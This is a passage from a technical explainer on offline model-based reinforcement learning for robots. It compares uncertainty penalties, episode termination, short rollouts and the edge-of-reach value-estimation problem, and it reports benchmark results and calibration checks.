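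The exception was the hopping machine, also with half-expert recordings, where the penalty lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7. A policy that only imitated the recordings scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) remarks more generally that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the data include expert behaviour. The company should therefore always compare a penalised policy with one that only imitates its driver.

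A policy trained with a penalty can still go beyond the recorded behaviour. In another test, the recordings showed HalfCheetah running, but the policy was rewarded for jumping while running. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under this new reward, while trained policies averaged 2,971 without a penalty and 4,017 with MOPO's penalty.

### Ending the episode in unfamiliar situations

MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi and others published in 2020, replaces the gradual penalty with a threshold and ends the simulated episode when the predictors' disagreement exceeds it. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. With a threshold, a delivery robot could never learn a route that crosses two metres of unrecorded pavement, however good the rest of the route was.

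The company must also give aborted trips a low enough value. Its robot loses a point for every minute a trip takes, so if aborting a trip only stopped it from losing more points, a slow robot could gain by driving somewhere unfamiliar and ending the trip early.

### Short rollouts from recorded states

MBPO (Janner et al., 2019) limits how far errors can accumulate by starting each rollout from a recorded state and running it for only a few steps. The policy learns from both these rollouts and the recordings. The reasoning is similar to that behind the safe horizon. MOPO also uses short rollouts and adds its uncertainty penalty to them.

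Short rollouts do little against an error that takes effect in a single step. If a rollout starts from a recorded position beside the kerb, one command is enough to drive the robot off it, and the simulator wrongly predicts a smooth landing. Short rollouts also limit what a policy can practise. At ten commands a second, a five-step rollout lasts half a second, so the policy would practise only the first half second of an unrecorded path through a park.

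### A walking robot trained from recordings alone

RWM-U, a follow-up to the Robotic World Model that Singh audited, combines these ideas. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) give the network five output heads, each of which predicts the robot's next state. They subtract the heads' disagreement from the reward and start every rollout from a recorded state, but let each rollout run for 100 steps.

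They then trained policies for a simulated ANYmal with different penalty weights $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or less, the policies earned high imagined rewards but often collided or could not walk when tested. With $\lambda$ at 2 or more, they mostly stood still or made small, useless movements. A weight of 1 worked well. The usable range was therefore narrow, and finding it required tests in the target system, because weak penalties also gave high imagined rewards.

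Li and colleagues also trained a policy from about an hour of recordings of a real ANYmal (some 180,000 steps), and a video shows the robot walking under the policy's control. None of the recordings contained a fall. A policy can therefore succeed without recorded falls, though their absence probably contributed to the failure of Singh's rebuilt simulators. Li and colleagues attribute the success to the penalty, which kept the policy within the narrow range of behaviour that the recordings covered.

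The penalty was not enough when Singh rebuilt the five-headed network from only 200 seconds of recordings. Of the two policies he then trained with the penalty, one stood still and the other fell in every test episode.

### Disagreement ranks errors but understates them

A penalty is useful only if disagreement is larger where the simulator is more wrong. Singh checked this by replaying the recorded commands in the released version of RWM-U. After 100 steps, disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.90. This is partly because both grow as a rollout gets longer. But among predictions at the same depth in the same rollout, the correlation was still 0.42, so disagreement carries information about where errors are.

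The disagreement was far too small. If it were *calibrated*, 68% of outcomes would lie within one standard deviation of the average prediction, but at 100 steps only 4.6% did. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps.

Disagreement is too small by a factor that grows during the rollout, so no single value of $\lambda$ can correct it at every step. A penalty of the right strength at the first step is nearly five times too weak at the hundredth, where errors are largest.

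Singh found several causes of the overconfidence. The five heads share 89% of each predictor's parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Five separately trained networks were about twice as well calibrated, though still much too confident. The released code also feeds the average prediction back to every head after each step, which prevents their rollouts from drifting apart. When each head continued from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

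MOPO's original measure would have been almost useless in this network. Each head also predicts a standard deviation for its own output, but the released code trains it by drawing a random sample from the prediction and minimising the squared error. If the head predicts an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the true outcome is $y$, the expected loss is

$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2,$$

which is always smallest at $\sigma=0$. One step ahead, the predicted standard deviations were about 1,800 times smaller than the errors. RWM-U avoids the problem only because its penalty ignores them.

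Rescaling the disagreement separately for each horizon brought one-standard-deviation coverage to within ten percentage points of the target, but at 100 steps two standard deviations covered 84% of outcomes instead of 95%. Large errors were still more common than the rescaled disagreement implied, and a policy can gain most from these errors.

The released model may have been trained on the walks in this test, which would make the results look better than they are. The commands also came from recordings, so a correlation of 0.90 along recorded walks doesn't show that disagreement would be high in the states a newly trained policy reaches.

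### A policy that learned to end the episode

A penalty can also cause failures. In the simulator that Singh trained from scratch on 6 million steps, imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to a single step over 2,000 updates. The heads disagreed so much that the penalty outweighed any reward for walking. If each step earns 1 point and is penalised 1.5, walking for 100 steps scores −50, while falling after one step scores −0.5.

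The policy didn't need a false prediction to gain from falling, so this isn't simulator exploitation. The penalty had changed the goal so that falling was the best strategy. The heads' disagreement averaged 0.46 while the original policy walked in the released model, but it was between 1.08 and 2.04 in Singh's simulators, so the same $\lambda$ gave a much larger penalty. The RWM-U paper defines disagreement as a variance, but the code uses a standard deviation, so copying $\lambda$ from the paper into a new program may give a penalty of the wrong strength.

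### A learned score for generated video

Video simulators for robot arms take a lot of compute to train, so training five of them is often impractical. *HaWMPO* instead trains one extra network to predict how unreliable each generated eight-frame clip is. To create its training data, the simulator generates clips from recorded commands, and a program compares them with the real camera footage on image content, depth, motion and picture quality. This comparison gives each clip a score $H$, from 0 (reliable) to 1 (unreliable), which the network learns to predict without access to the real footage.

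In a test on 50 clips that people had labelled, the network gave a hallucinated clip a higher score than a sound one in about 94% of pairs. Picture quality alone identified the hallucinated clip in only 31% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp image is no sign that a prediction is right.

During training, the reward for a clip becomes $(1-\alpha H)R$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty is milder than MOPO's. With $\alpha=0.3$, a successful grasp that is entirely hallucinated ($H=1$) keeps 70% of its reward, while an accurately simulated failure gets none. Because the training algorithm compares attempts, it will still favour the false success.

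The table gives success rates on three groups of LIBERO tasks, with the video simulator fixed throughout.

| Task group | Without the score | With the score, $\alpha=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Object | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% |

Raising $\alpha$ to 1 increased the success rate on the Goal tasks to 66.2%, but 0.3 worked better for the other two groups. As with RWM-U, the best strength depended on the task and was found only by testing in the target system. On a real G1 robot, the policy trained with the score succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for *WoVR* and 27 for the starting policy, differences that could easily be due to chance.

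The score has the same weakness as disagreement. It was trained on clips of recorded commands, so a policy that trains against it for long enough may find hallucinations that the score does not detect.

### Failure in a perfect simulator

All these methods assume that policies fail because the simulator is wrong. Sims, Lu and colleagues tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) by replacing the learned simulator with the true dynamics and leaving the rest of the training method unchanged. A perfect simulator has no uncertainty, so the penalties of MOPO, MOReL and similar methods all become zero. The policies did not improve, which suggests that simulator error is not the only problem.

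Many of them collapsed. The table shows the scores of MOBILE, a more recent penalty method, on some of the nine sets of recordings.

| Machine and recordings | Learned simulator | True dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| HalfCheetah, half expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, half expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker, half expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

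Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to short rollouts. A policy that practises for five steps at a time still has to care about what happens later, so the method trains a second network, $Q(s,a)$, to estimate the total future reward from each state and action. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, training moves the estimate towards

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

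The step corrects the estimate for $s$ using the estimate for $s'$. If another rollout continues past $s'$, that estimate is corrected too. But suppose the robot needs exactly five steps to reach a spot from the nearest recorded position. With five-step rollouts, the spot appears only at the end of a rollout, so its estimate is never corrected. Sims and colleagues call such states *edge-of-reach*.

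The network's estimate for that spot is a guess that nothing corrects. If it is 40 points too high, the error spreads back to earlier steps, shrinking by only 1% per step when $\gamma=0.99$. The policy then heads for the overrated spot, so training relies on the false estimate more often. Because one network produces all the estimates, raising some of them can also raise the one at the edge, and the values can grow without limit.

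A small experiment supports this explanation. An agent moved around a plane with perfectly known dynamics, training on 10-step rollouts although a full episode lasted 30 steps. It improved at first, but later ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary place at the edge. When the researchers supplied the correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

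On the Walker task with half-expert recordings, the estimated values rose above ten billion when training used the learned simulator without a penalty. Values that high would require rewards of about 100 million per step. The simulator's rewards averaged 3.96 per step, the same as the true rewards, so false rewards can't explain the rise.

Sims and colleagues propose training at least ten value networks and using the lowest of their estimates. The estimates differ most for states the networks never trained on, so this lowers the values at the edge. With the true dynamics, the method scored between 76 and 109 on all nine sets of recordings. With learned simulators, it came close to the best penalty methods without penalising simulator error. However, it also discourages the policy from heading for good states beyond the edge.

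### What this implies for blaming the simulator

The result doesn't show that simulator exploitation is rare. With a perfect simulator, nobody would need to stop rollouts after a few steps, and Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's learned simulators were already very accurate over short rollouts. Edge-of-reach states also can't explain the vanishing fireballs in Doom, because that agent trained on complete games without a value network.

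An uncertainty penalty can help for a reason other than the one its designers gave. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the recordings, where the simulator is more uncertain, so penalising uncertainty can also keep a policy away from those states. The correlation between MOPO's penalty and the value networks' disagreement was only 0.27 to 0.49 on three tasks, so this explanation of why penalties work is plausible but incomplete.

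When a policy trained on short rollouts fails on the street, the company can find out whether the training method or the simulator is at fault by comparing the value network's estimate with the rewards the policy earns in full-length simulated episodes and on the street. If the estimate is far above the simulated reward, the training method is at fault, and a more accurate simulator might even make matters worse. If the policy does well in the simulator but badly on the street, the simulator is at fault. The simulated reward is the least certain of the three numbers because long rollouts drift, but measuring it requires no new trials.

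### Testing a policy trained with a safeguard

The company still needs paired trials if it uses a safeguard, and tuning the safeguard can use up some of them. If the company chooses $\lambda$ by results on the street, it needs to run new trials of the chosen policy, as it would for any policy picked as the best of several.

The trials can also test the penalty. In theory, a policy's penalised value is a lower limit on its true value. If the simulator gives a penalised value of 9 points a trip and the robot averages 4 over enough street trials to rule out bad luck, the penalty was too small somewhere along the policy's route. If the robot averages 11, the penalty was large enough for this policy. A policy trained with a smaller $\lambda$ might do better, but it would go to less familiar places, and the company would have to test it there.
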